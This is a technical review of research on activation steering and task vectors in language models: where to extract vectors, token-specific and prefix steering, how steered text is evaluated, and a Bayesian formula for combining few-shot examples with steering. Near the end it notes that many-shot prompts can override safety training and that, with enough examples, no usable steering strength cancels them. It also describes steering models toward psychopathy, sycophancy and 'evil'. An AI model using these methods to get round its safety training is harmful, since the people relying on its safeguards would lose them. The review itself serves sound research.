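Most research on task vectors has used a few dozen tasks at most, nearly all with one-word answers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a set of 3,096 tasks, including rewriting, classification and open-ended writing. The tasks come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs, and large language models wrote at least 30 examples for each. The paper tests Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B using Hendel and colleagues' method, with task vectors from six-shot prompts. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, and its scores agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 50.

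The vectors worked best at a middle layer in both models, layer 15 of 32 in Llama and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen. Even at the best layer, Llama's average correctness was below 3 out of 10. The vectors worked well on single-step tasks, such as putting a sentence into the imperative or naming the topic of a headline. On tasks with several steps, the models with the vector often did no better than with no examples, although they solved the tasks when the same examples were in the prompt. When asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector only repeated the three words in different orders.

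Tikhonov and colleagues then examined a multi-step task in which Llama had to turn a description of a car into a short record with the fields "color", "city" and "model", after seven examples. They compared a single vector at the arrow with a series of vectors, each taken at layer 15 from the matching position in an example's output. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions, with no examples in the prompt.

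| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| the model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had no effect. The other vectors carried an instruction rather than a specific word. For instance, an activation taken from just before "green" in the example made the model write "gray" for a gray car. The useful information for each part of the output therefore sits at the token just before that part. Using these activations requires knowing in advance which position in the example corresponds to which position in the answer, which is easy for a record with a fixed format and hard for free text.

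### Where to read the vector

A broader comparison points to the same positions. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the injection fixed and changed only the text and token from which they took the activations. They tested four kinds of behaviour in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: mentioning a given thing, adopting a style or persona, refusing, and giving readable nonsense. A language model judged the answers, which counted only if they showed the behaviour and were still normal, readable text.

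The best of these first sources, with a success rate of 0.476, was the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour but contains no answer. Averaging over a prompt together with its answer gave 0.426. Texts that contained only an answer showing the behaviour gave about 0.2. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector comes from the point where the model is about to show the behaviour, and that text already showing it is a poor source.

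On 16 word-relation tasks, such as antonyms, vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over a text that included the answer. Once "small" follows "big", the model no longer has to work out the antonym. Another test used vectors averaged over both prompt and answer, and removed their component along a direction computed from the pre-answer activations. This lowered success by 8 to 22 percentage points, so part of those vectors' effect had come from that component.

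Function vectors and task vectors come from the last arrow in the prompt, just before the answer. Liu and colleagues take their vector from the end of a finished sentence, and CAA uses the activation at the answer letter, after the letter has appeared. In Ye and colleagues' grid, the conditions closest to these last two methods scored 0.22 and 0.25, though they don't match either method exactly.

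Examples alone were a weaker source of vectors than an instruction followed by examples, which was best in all three models. The activation at the chosen token also contains much that is unrelated to the behaviour, such as the last question and the start of the answer, so Ye and colleagues subtract the activation for the same ending without the instruction and examples. For example, if the full prompt tells the model to mention dogs and ends in "I feel less stressed with my", they subtract the activation from running only the last question and this unfinished answer. Compared with the usual subtraction of negative examples, this raised the success of mean vectors from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. All of these scores are the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so a user who has to fix the settings beforehand should expect lower ones.

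### Why a constant push falls short

Even a well-chosen vector usually goes into the model in the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does instead. They let the model answer a question with a steering prompt in front of it, and then ran the model on the same answer again without that prompt. For each token yᵢ of the answer, at a given layer, they define the prompt's intervention as

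Δᵢ = activation of yᵢ with the steering prompt − activation of yᵢ without it.

By definition, adding Δᵢ to the second activation gives the first. Prompting is therefore a form of activation steering with a separate vector for every token. The definition also covers demonstrations, but the steering prompts in the experiments are mainly written instructions.

CAA adds the same m·d at every token, so it could match the prompt only if every Δᵢ had the same direction and length. In fact, the lengths vary widely. When a prompt asked Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, Δᵢ was large at sentence boundaries and where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and close to zero at many other tokens.

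Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction but let its size depend on the token:

steered activation = v + m · λ(v) · d, with λ(v) = max(0, w·v + b).

Here v is the token's activation, and training sets the vector w, the number b and the direction d. If w = (1, 0), b = −2, d = (3, 1) and m = 1, a token with v = (1, 2) gives λ = 0, so its activation doesn't change. A token with v = (4, 1) gives λ = 2, and its activation becomes (10, 3). This is called a prompt steering replacement model, and it can act at one layer or at all of them.

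The training data are answers that the model wrote with the steering prompt. On the persona and instruction benchmarks, they generally include only coherent answers that show the behaviour. The replacement model sees only the plain question and is trained either to minimise the squared difference between its activations and those under the steering prompt, or to maximise the probability of the collected answer. An extra penalty keeps λ from being zero at every token.

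The first benchmark covers three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. One language model scores the trait from 0 to 100 and another scores coherence. Because stronger steering can always increase the trait while making the text worse, Heyman and Vandeputte adjust m until coherence equals that of ordinary prompting, then compare the trait scores.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
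|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant, one layer, trained to match activations | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer, trained to match activations | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers, trained to match activations | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific, all layers, trained to match activations | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Steering prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

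The difference of means, the method behind CAA, scores very poorly here. With the coherence requirement loosened to 80 out of 100, it scores 46 to 75, while the one-layer token-specific model scores 83 to 99. The table also shows that the constant push is only part of the problem, because training a constant vector raises the score a lot, and the token-specific coefficient hardly matters when all layers are used. A possible explanation from Heyman and Vandeputte is that a constant push at one layer leaves the activations further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering, but later layers partly correct this, and the intervention there begins to resemble the prompt's own pattern.

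The second benchmark, IFEval, tests format instructions. Across four models, prompts that included the instruction got 62–86% right. A constant one-layer vector trained to make the answers probable got 11–19%, the token-specific version got 55–66%, and the all-layer token-specific version got 61–72%. In Gemma 2 9B, the all-layer version also reduced coherence from 95 to 82. For several instructions, matching the prompt's activations barely worked, which suggests that a single direction per layer cannot reproduce their effect. Some instructions also contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a fixed vector cannot change with that number.

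AxBench, the third benchmark, covers 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. Its score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the question, so a poor rating on any of them lowers the whole score. The all-layer token-specific model outscored prompting by 0.87 to 0.73 in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 1.12 to 1.08 in the 9-billion-parameter one. The difference of means scored 0.18 and 0.32, respectively. In the smaller model, the gain over prompting came with a noticeable loss of relevance.

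### Prefix steering

If a prompt's influence is concentrated in a few places, it might be enough to steer in a few places. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start from what a single attention head does with an added prompt token. Let the last token of the question have attention weight a₁ and value v₁ (the content that the head copies), and let the added token have weight a₂ and value v₂, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The head's output stays exactly the same if one token replaces both, provided that its weight is a₁ + a₂ and its value is

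(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂).

With a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the merged token needs a weight of 4 and a value of ¾v₁ + ¼v₂. Zhu and Zhu prove that adding one suitable vector to the question's last token achieves both. Part of the vector moves the value to the required average. The rest points in a direction that changes the key but not the value, so it can set the weight independently. The proof assumes that such a direction exists and that the rest of the context stays fixed.

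This matches a prompt for one head and one query. The match can fail when a later token brings a different query, but the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from a certain set. Longer prompts and more steered tokens shrink that set. Zhu and Zhu measured the errors in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and found that they behaved as predicted. The result suggests that steering more tokens doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt any better. It doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model writes freely.

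Prefix steering adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few, and leaves later tokens unsteered. This vector differs from the one in the proof, which would change with every prompt, although in OLMo 3 7B the two point in partly similar directions. Steering one position more strongly can partly replace steering many positions weakly. To approximately match the attention head's output, the strength must be multiplied by the total attention on all the steered positions divided by the attention on the one that remains. If that position receives a quarter of the total, it needs four times the strength.

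Zhu and Zhu tested four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Besides control, they measured accuracy, using hard multiple-choice questions for the first three tasks and the mathematics problems for the other two. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gives and usually reduced accuracy less, though steering every token gave stronger control in some cases. Schedules that weaken the steering gradually or adapt it to each token did not consistently beat simply stopping after a fixed number of tokens.

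How steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, which the models tend to do anyway. Steering did better on refusals and on writing the answer in plain text, which goes against the models' habit of boxing it. The prompts, such as a request to respond politely and respectfully, were one or two sentences long and contained no demonstrations, so a more careful prompt might narrow the gap.

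Zhu and Zhu do not know how steering one token can affect text that comes much later. Steering may set a lasting internal state, or it may change the first generated words, which then influence the rest as part of the context. In one example, the first word after the steered token was "Sorry", and a model that has written "Sorry" would probably go on to refuse. The second explanation is harder to apply to the format of a final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning.

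## How are the bias and the quality of steered text measured?

The experiments described so far used very different tests. Difference-of-means vectors clearly shifted multiple-choice answers in the work of Panickssery and colleagues but did poorly on free text in AxBench, the benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). The two studies used different models and behaviours as well as different measures, and a vector that changes a model's choice between two letters may not produce a readable paragraph.

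### Forced choices

The simplest test is to ask the model a question with two possible answers and compute the probability of each from its logits, so nobody has to judge any text. Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 statements for each personality, with "Yes" as the answer that matches the personality for half of them and "No" for the other half. If steering only makes the model more likely to say "Yes", its score rises on one half by roughly as much as it falls on the other.

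Let p be the probability of the matching answer when only the two answers count. Its log odds are then the difference between the two logits:

log(p / (1 − p)) = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer.

Equal shifts in log odds look unequal in probability, as the table shows for a shift of 2.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
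| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

The choice between probability and log odds matters a lot when steering is combined with examples. Suppose that examples alone raise the probability from 1% to 50%. A vector that adds 6 points without the examples then adds 38 points with them, as if the examples had made it stronger, although its effect in log odds is the same. If the examples had raised the probability to 99%, the same vector would have added less than 1 point.

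Log odds can mislead in the other direction, because a rise in probability from 1% to 7% hardly ever changes what the model answers. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, to answer factually. On 1,024 new questions, the vector raised the average logit difference by 0.37 but did not reliably change the share of correct answers. Steering did not reliably change that share in the other two models they tested either.

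Steering can also improve a score by causing the wrong behaviour. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user asserts a wrong answer and one where the user asserts the correct one. A vector against sycophancy should make the model contradict the mistaken user and still agree with the correct one. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score with the mistaken user in all four cases, but in three of them it lowered the score with the correct user, which looks more like a general tendency to contradict people. The exception was Qwen scored on complete answer choices.

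Three people then rated the two models' free answers to the same 64 pairs of prompts, and the models' ranking reversed. When the user was mistaken, steering raised the share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by less than 2 in Qwen. Neither model got worse when the user was correct. The sample is small, but a forced-choice score evidently can't replace a test of free text.

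### Steerability

Measuring the average log odds at one strength does not show how they change with strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured them at seven strengths from m = −1.5 to m = 1.5 in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability. If the average log odds are −2 at m = −1, −1 at m = 0 and 0.2 at m = 1, the slope is (0.2 + 2) / 2 = 1.1, so each unit of strength adds about 1.1 to the log odds. A negative slope means that the vector lowers the log odds it was meant to raise.

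The slope can be computed for a whole dataset or for each question separately. The dataset's slope is an average, so it can hide differences between questions. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the dataset's slope is 0.5, which looks like a weak but working vector. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found that almost half of the questions in several datasets had a negative slope. They called such questions anti-steerable.

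Part of the spread comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters A and B, and the words "Yes" and "No", in the data they used to build the vectors. The models were still easier to steer towards the matching answer when it was a particular letter or word, and the letter or word that made steering easier varied between datasets. Correcting a model's general preference for "A" doesn't help, because the change under steering depends on the letter. In many datasets, most of the spread remained unexplained.

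Braun measured the same problem more recently, with 500 test questions for each of 36 behaviours. He counted the questions whose log odds were lower at m = 1 than in the unsteered model. This definition is slightly different, but the result was similar. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% for single behaviours. Braun also tried building the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which contained five demonstrations. None was clearly better, and between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way with each kind.

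The share of questions whose log odds fall counts a fall of 0.01 the same as a fall of 3, so it should be reported with the size of the changes.

A vector's effect also depends on the prompt. Tan and colleagues tested vectors in new settings by dividing each vector's steerability in the new setting by that of a vector built there. If the original vector has a slope of 0.6 under a new system prompt and the vector built for that prompt has a slope of 1.0, the relative steerability is 0.6. Vectors generally carried over reasonably well, but less well where the new prompt had already changed the model's behaviour. Demonstrations are meant to change behaviour, so a slope measured on bare questions may not apply to a few-shot prompt.

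### Comparison with random directions

Adding almost any vector to the activations changes the output somewhat, so a measured effect needs a baseline. The usual choice is a random vector of the same length. Luo and colleagues object that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. They instead adjust the strength of every vector until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

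KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i without and with steering. They set it to about 0.1, which is what one gets when a 50/50 choice between two tokens becomes 71/29.

At this setting, the CAA vector against sycophancy raised Qwen3-14B's logit difference by 4.23 on 128 questions. Random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. Directions only loosely similar to the CAA vector, with a cosine of about 0.3, had 73% of its effect. Beating random directions is therefore fairly easy, and it doesn't prove that the vector is the only direction for the behaviour. All of these figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

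### Projection on the steering vector

Researchers can also look inside the model and measure how far an activation lies along the steering vector. Braun uses a convenient scale. Let μ be the midpoint between the average activation of texts that show the behaviour and the average of those that don't. The position of an activation v is then

position = 2 (v − μ)·d / (d·d).

The position equals 1 at the first average and −1 at the second. In the example that introduced CAA, the averages were (4, 3.5) and (1, 2.5), so μ = (2.5, 3) and d = (3, 1). The new prompt's activation, (1, 2), has position 2 × (−5.5) / 10 = −1.1. Steering with m = 1 moves it to (4, 3), which has position 0.9.

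Like the dot product with d, the position rises by the same amount for every activation, here 2m. The projection therefore rises at the layer where the vector is added whether or not the model's answer changes, so it isn't evidence that steering worked. The projection is more informative about prompts, because they can move the activation anywhere. *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, uses the projection at the last token of a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to predict the chatbot's character.

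Even then, the score means little for the behaviours that are hardest to steer, because Braun's two groups of texts overlap heavily along d. Scores for different vectors are also hard to compare. *Neural Transparency* divides each projection by the length of the vector, but its scores still have very different scales for different traits. Braun's formula always puts the two averages 2 apart, but the spread around them can vary.

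It is safer to report the projection alongside measures of what the model does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines it with a rating from 0 to 100 by another language model and with the steered model's choices, such as how many dollars it gives away when it can divide a sum freely.

### Model judges and the joint score

For free text there are no two logits to compare, and most researchers now let another language model grade the output. For AxBench, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, gives every text three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The joint score is their harmonic mean, as Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, write out:

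score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. The table compares it with an ordinary average for four invented answers by a model that someone has steered towards carrots.

| Answer | C | I | F | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "carrot" and ignores the question | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Answers well, without carrots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Full of carrots, but awkward and half off the question | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
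| Answers well and mentions carrots in passing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

The broken text scores a third of the maximum with an ordinary average but zero with the harmonic mean. Wu and colleagues show a real example, in which gibberish from a steered model scored 1 for the concept and 0 for everything else.

The first two rows also show a drawback of the joint score, which is 0 both when steering is too strong and when it is too weak. Jin and colleagues therefore also plot the three ratings separately against steering strength. The result depends, too, on whether the ratings are combined or averaged first. If half of a model's answers are like the first row and half like the second, every answer scores 0, but each of the three ratings averages 1, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 1. Averaging first would therefore give a middling score to a method that never produced a usable text.

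Heyman and Vandeputte held coherence fixed and compared only the strength of the trait, so they did not need a score that combines the two. The result is easier to interpret, but it depends on the level of coherence they chose.

### Do the judges agree with people?

All of this assumes that the judge's ratings are roughly right. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which found that steering often damaged fluency. They adapted the three AxBench ratings and used OLMo 2 32B, an open model, as the judge. (They call AxBench's joint score a geometric mean, but it is a harmonic mean.) They then rated 1,200 of the texts themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced each one.

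They report agreement as a linear kappa. It compares the average distance between two raters' scores with the distance that chance alone would give:

kappa = 1 − (observed distance / distance expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table has 1,188 texts in each row.

| Rating | Same score | One apart | Two apart | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
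| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |

The judge's ratings were closer to people's ratings for fluency than for the concept, with average distances of 0.17 and 0.21, yet its kappa for fluency is lower. The kappa formula implies that chance would have given average distances of about 0.44 for fluency and 0.96 for the concept. The fluency ratings must therefore have varied much less, which makes close agreement by chance more likely. On 30 further texts that all of the human raters scored, their agreement with each other averaged 0.82.

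Agreement on instruction following was low because in 176 cases the people gave a 1 and the judge a 2, mostly for texts that elaborate on the instruction without carrying it out. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" defined what a belief is. Macocco and colleagues say that once this mismatch is taken into account, agreement is close to that for the other ratings. They also found that the judge agreed better with them when it gave its score before its explanation, the reverse of the order in AxBench.

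The raters were the researchers themselves, so outsiders might have agreed with the judge less. A judge that recognises carrots in a text may also fail at subtler questions. Luo and colleagues had a Gemma model decide, among other things, whether an answer corrected the user's false claim. They had set a minimum of 0.80 in advance for its macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the categories. The model scored 0.56 against three human raters, who were nearly unanimous, and 0 in at least one category. Luo and colleagues therefore based their main result on the human ratings alone.

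### Perplexity and repetition

Before model judges became common, researchers usually checked fluency with perplexity, and many still do. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability that some language model gives to the t-th of n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Low values are supposed to indicate natural text.

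However, steered models often get stuck in repetition, and repetition is easy to predict. Macocco and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate model and give several examples, three of which are below. The last column is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Text | Perplexity | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 3 of 18 = 0.17 |
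| A storybook sentence about a young rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.5 | 19 of 21 = 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 6 of 7 = 0.86 |

The broken text has by far the best perplexity of the three, and the grammatical question has the worst. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation with the judge's fluency rating was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the share of distinct words.

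The share of distinct words is therefore good for detecting repetition, but it is not a general measure of fluency. A random list of words would get a perfect 1. The share also falls as texts get longer, because even good prose reuses words like "the", so only texts of similar length can be compared. The correlation is between averages for whole groups of texts, and it uses the judge's ratings, not people's. Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that the measure would detect damage subtler than repetition.

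Measures of the concept that take little compute can give repetitive text a high score. Macocco and colleagues used a small language model to convert the word "carrot" and each text into vectors, then took the cosine between them. Averages of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept rating. But the text that repeats "Carrots are carrot" scored 0.60, while a sensible passage about carrots as a source of vitamin A scored 0.54. A high concept score is therefore of little use without a measure of quality.

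### Task benchmarks

Fluent text can still be wrong, so many papers also test the steered model on tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour. MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test that Panickssery and colleagues used, is the usual choice. It has clear right answers and can be scored without a judge.

Macocco and colleagues criticise MMLU on two grounds. It mostly tests whether a model recognises facts, which steering towards a style or a character may not affect, and it is multiple-choice, so it doesn't test the model's writing. A model could therefore keep its MMLU score and still start repeating itself after two sentences. Harder tasks with longer answers, such as the mathematics problems that Zhu and Zhu used, are closer to normal use.

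Small losses are also hard to detect. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point drop could easily be noise. Comparing the steered and unsteered models' answers question by question helps, but finding "no significant loss" on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that there was none.

### Choosing the strength on separate data

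Nearly every measure above depends on m, so a researcher who tries many values and reports the best score will overstate how well the method works. Suppose ten strengths all have a true score of 0.50, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten measured scores will average about 0.58. Searching over layers as well increases the overstatement.

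The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure on another. AxBench uses half of the instructions for each concept to select the strength and the other half to score it. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the final test. Luo and colleagues were stricter and set the strength only by how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated prompts, so the behaviour scores never influenced it. However, the vector may work better at a different strength.

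Jin and colleagues object that even the AxBench procedure overstates how well steering works, because it picks a new strength for every concept, and someone who wants to use a vector may have no graded prompts for choosing the strength. They report their own method at one fixed setting for all concepts. Few-shot prompts pose a similar problem. The demonstrations have already shifted the model's log odds before the vector is added, so a strength chosen on questions without demonstrations may well be too high.

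## What happens when examples and a steering vector are applied together?

For corrigibility, Panickssery and colleagues found that the effects of an instruction and a steering vector added almost exactly in log odds. They tested only one instruction and one steering strength, too few to show how the two combine in general. Bigelow and colleagues ran a much fuller test, using examples instead of instructions. They varied both the number of examples and the steering strength m, and found that a formula with four parameters predicts the average answer over a wide range of both. They derive the formula from Bayes' rule, treating examples as evidence for a behaviour and steering as a change in its prior probability. The formula summarizes their data well, but it is much less certain that models work the way the derivation assumes.

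### Varying the examples and the strength

The prompts are the "Yes" or "No" chats introduced earlier, in which every answer matches one personality. Bigelow and colleagues used five personalities: psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and two kinds of moral nihilism, one of them the belief that life has no meaning. The last question is left unanswered, and they record the probability the model gives to the matching answer. They picked these personalities because the model seldom matches them without examples but nearly always does by 128 examples, so the experiment covers the whole transition.

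The researchers tested 25 numbers of examples from 0 to 128 and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, 21 of them between −1 and 1. For each of the 825 combinations, they drew 100 random sequences of examples with a random final question, which makes 82,500 runs for every pairing of a model with a personality. They computed the steering vector by applying contrastive activation addition (CAA) to single questions. To choose the layer, they tried every second layer at strengths −1, 0 and 1 and kept the most effective: layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B. All the models were instruction-tuned and had 4-bit weights to save computation.

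In the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the matching answer rises slowly over the first few examples, then quickly, and levels off near 100%. A positive steering strength m shifts this curve to the left, so fewer examples produce the same behaviour, and a negative m shifts it to the right. For a fixed number of examples, the probability also follows an S-shaped curve as m changes, close to a straight line between m = −1 and m = 1. After many examples, the probability is near its ceiling at every m in the range where steering works predictably.

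### Examples as evidence

Bigelow and colleagues describe the model as weighing two hypotheses about itself: c, that it has the personality, and c′, that it doesn't. They call the probability of c the model's belief, and assume that it equals the probability of the matching answer. In log odds, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log odds of c after the examples = log odds of c before them + log [P(examples | c) / P(examples | c′)].

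The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence. Suppose every matching answer is 1.5 times as likely under c as under c′. Each example then adds log 1.5, or about 0.41, to the log odds, so ten examples add 4.1 and a hundred add 41.

Real models don't gain that much from long prompts. Earlier studies found that the benefit of the n-th example shrinks as a power of n, so Bigelow and colleagues let it add A/n^α, where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Replacing the sum with an integral gives the total for N examples:

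A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ (A / (1 − α)) · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α),

with γ standing for A / (1 − α). If γ = 0.8 and α = 0.4, the first example adds 0.8 to the log odds, the 16th adds 0.16 and the 65th adds 0.09.

The researchers added the exponent α to account for this slowdown, based on measurements of how models learn from long prompts. Bayes' rule alone does not produce the slowdown, because an ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would have α = 0, and the evidence would grow in proportion to N.

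### Steering as a change in the prior

For steering, the derivation relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the model reads the personality from the activation v with a linear rule,

log odds = w·v + k,

where w is a fixed vector and k a fixed number. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, so the log odds become

w·(v + m·d) + k = (w·v + k) + m(w·d).

They have risen by a·m, where a = w·d. The rise is the same for every v and therefore for every prompt, with or without examples. The same arithmetic raised the dot product in the CAA example by 10, regardless of the starting activation.

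Bigelow and colleagues also assume that w points along d and that the directions of different concepts are nearly perpendicular. The shift is constant even without these assumptions. If w points only partly along d, w·d is smaller and the same steering strength has less effect, but the effect still doesn't depend on the prompt. They fit a to the data because a CAA vector only approximates the true direction.

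Since the shift doesn't depend on the examples, they count it as a change in the prior. This is partly a choice of words, because a constant added to the prior and a constant amount of extra evidence give the same total. But the data can be used to test whether the shift is constant. Steering might have increased the effect of each example, as some forms of logit steering do, and this would change γ. The gap between the log odds for m = 0 and m = 1 would then widen as examples accumulate, whereas it stays the same if steering changes only the prior.

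### The formula and the crossover point

Adding the two effects gives the formula

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log odds without examples or steering. The probability of the matching answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)). The signs in the paper's own equations change between steps, but with this standard logistic function they are all plus signs. Earlier research on many-shot prompts that override safety training, such as that by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, suggests that such training mostly lowers the starting probability of an unwanted behaviour and leaves the model able to learn it from examples.

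The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which the two answers are equally likely, so the log odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If a·m + b is already positive, the model shows the behaviour without any examples and there is no crossover to compute.

With the invented values a = 1.5, b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.4, the unsteered model needs (4 / 0.8)^(1/0.6) = 5^1.67 examples, or about 15, to reach the crossover. Steering with m = 1 lowers this to about 7, and m = −1 raises it to about 25. The table gives the probability of the matching answer for several numbers of examples.

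| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | Gain from m = 0 to m = 1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 10.3% | 34.0% | 23.7 |
| 15 | 19.2% | 51.6% | 82.7% | 31.1 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.3 |

Steering adds 1.5 to the log odds in every row, but it changes the probability more than five times as much with 15 examples as with none, and hardly at all with 64.

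A steering vector of fixed strength replaces more examples as the prompt grows, because later examples add less evidence. At m = 1, it has the effect of adding about 3 examples to a prompt with none, 10 to a prompt with 15, and 17 to a prompt with 64. A modest vector could therefore save a lot of prompt text if the model still needed many examples to reach the crossover, but past that point it would add little.

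Steering against the examples is harder. In this illustration, bringing the probability back to 50% takes m = −1.6 after 32 examples, −3.8 after 64 and −7.1 after 128. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula holds at best for strengths between about −3 and 3, so with enough examples no usable strength can cancel their effect.

Bigelow and colleagues emphasise that behaviour can change suddenly when the number of examples or the steering strength crosses a boundary. How sudden the change looks depends on the parameters and on the scale of the graph's axis. In the illustration, the unsteered model goes from 10% to 90% between about 4 and 30 examples. This looks like a sharp step on the logarithmic axis usually used for many-shot results, but a user who adds examples one at a time would see a gradual rise.

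### How well the formula fits

For each model and personality, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the 100 runs at every combination of strength and number of examples. They fitted the four parameters to the 725 averages from 29 of the 33 strengths, giving less weight to the long plateaus where the probability stays near 100%. To test the formula, they left out the data for three neighbouring strengths (two in one case), fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing data. They repeated this until they had predicted the data for every strength once.

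The table shows the correlation r between predicted and measured values, which is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Experiment | r, probabilities | r, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personalities | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five personalities | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personalities | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personality questions | 0.98 | not reported |
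| Traits that the model shows anyway, such as openness | 0.87 | not reported |
| Sentiment with changed labels | 0.96 | not reported |

Llama-3.1-70B starts to match the personalities after only a few examples. A larger model might therefore reach the flat part of the curve within an ordinary few-shot prompt, leaving less room for steering to add anything. However, this inference is based on one model, and Bigelow and colleagues did not test the much larger commercial ones.

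Results also vary by personality within a single model. In Llama-3.1-8B, small steering strengths affect narcissism less than the other four personalities, and its crossover comes later. Bigelow and colleagues think the questions carry a weaker signal for narcissism, which would make both methods less effective. In the formula, a and γ would both be small.

In the openness test, b is high and the model already gives the matching answer most of the time. The probability of that answer rises more sharply or levels off earlier than the formula predicts. Steering still works, and the response to it has a similar shape. The correlation may be lower partly because the probabilities start near their maximum, which leaves less variation to explain.

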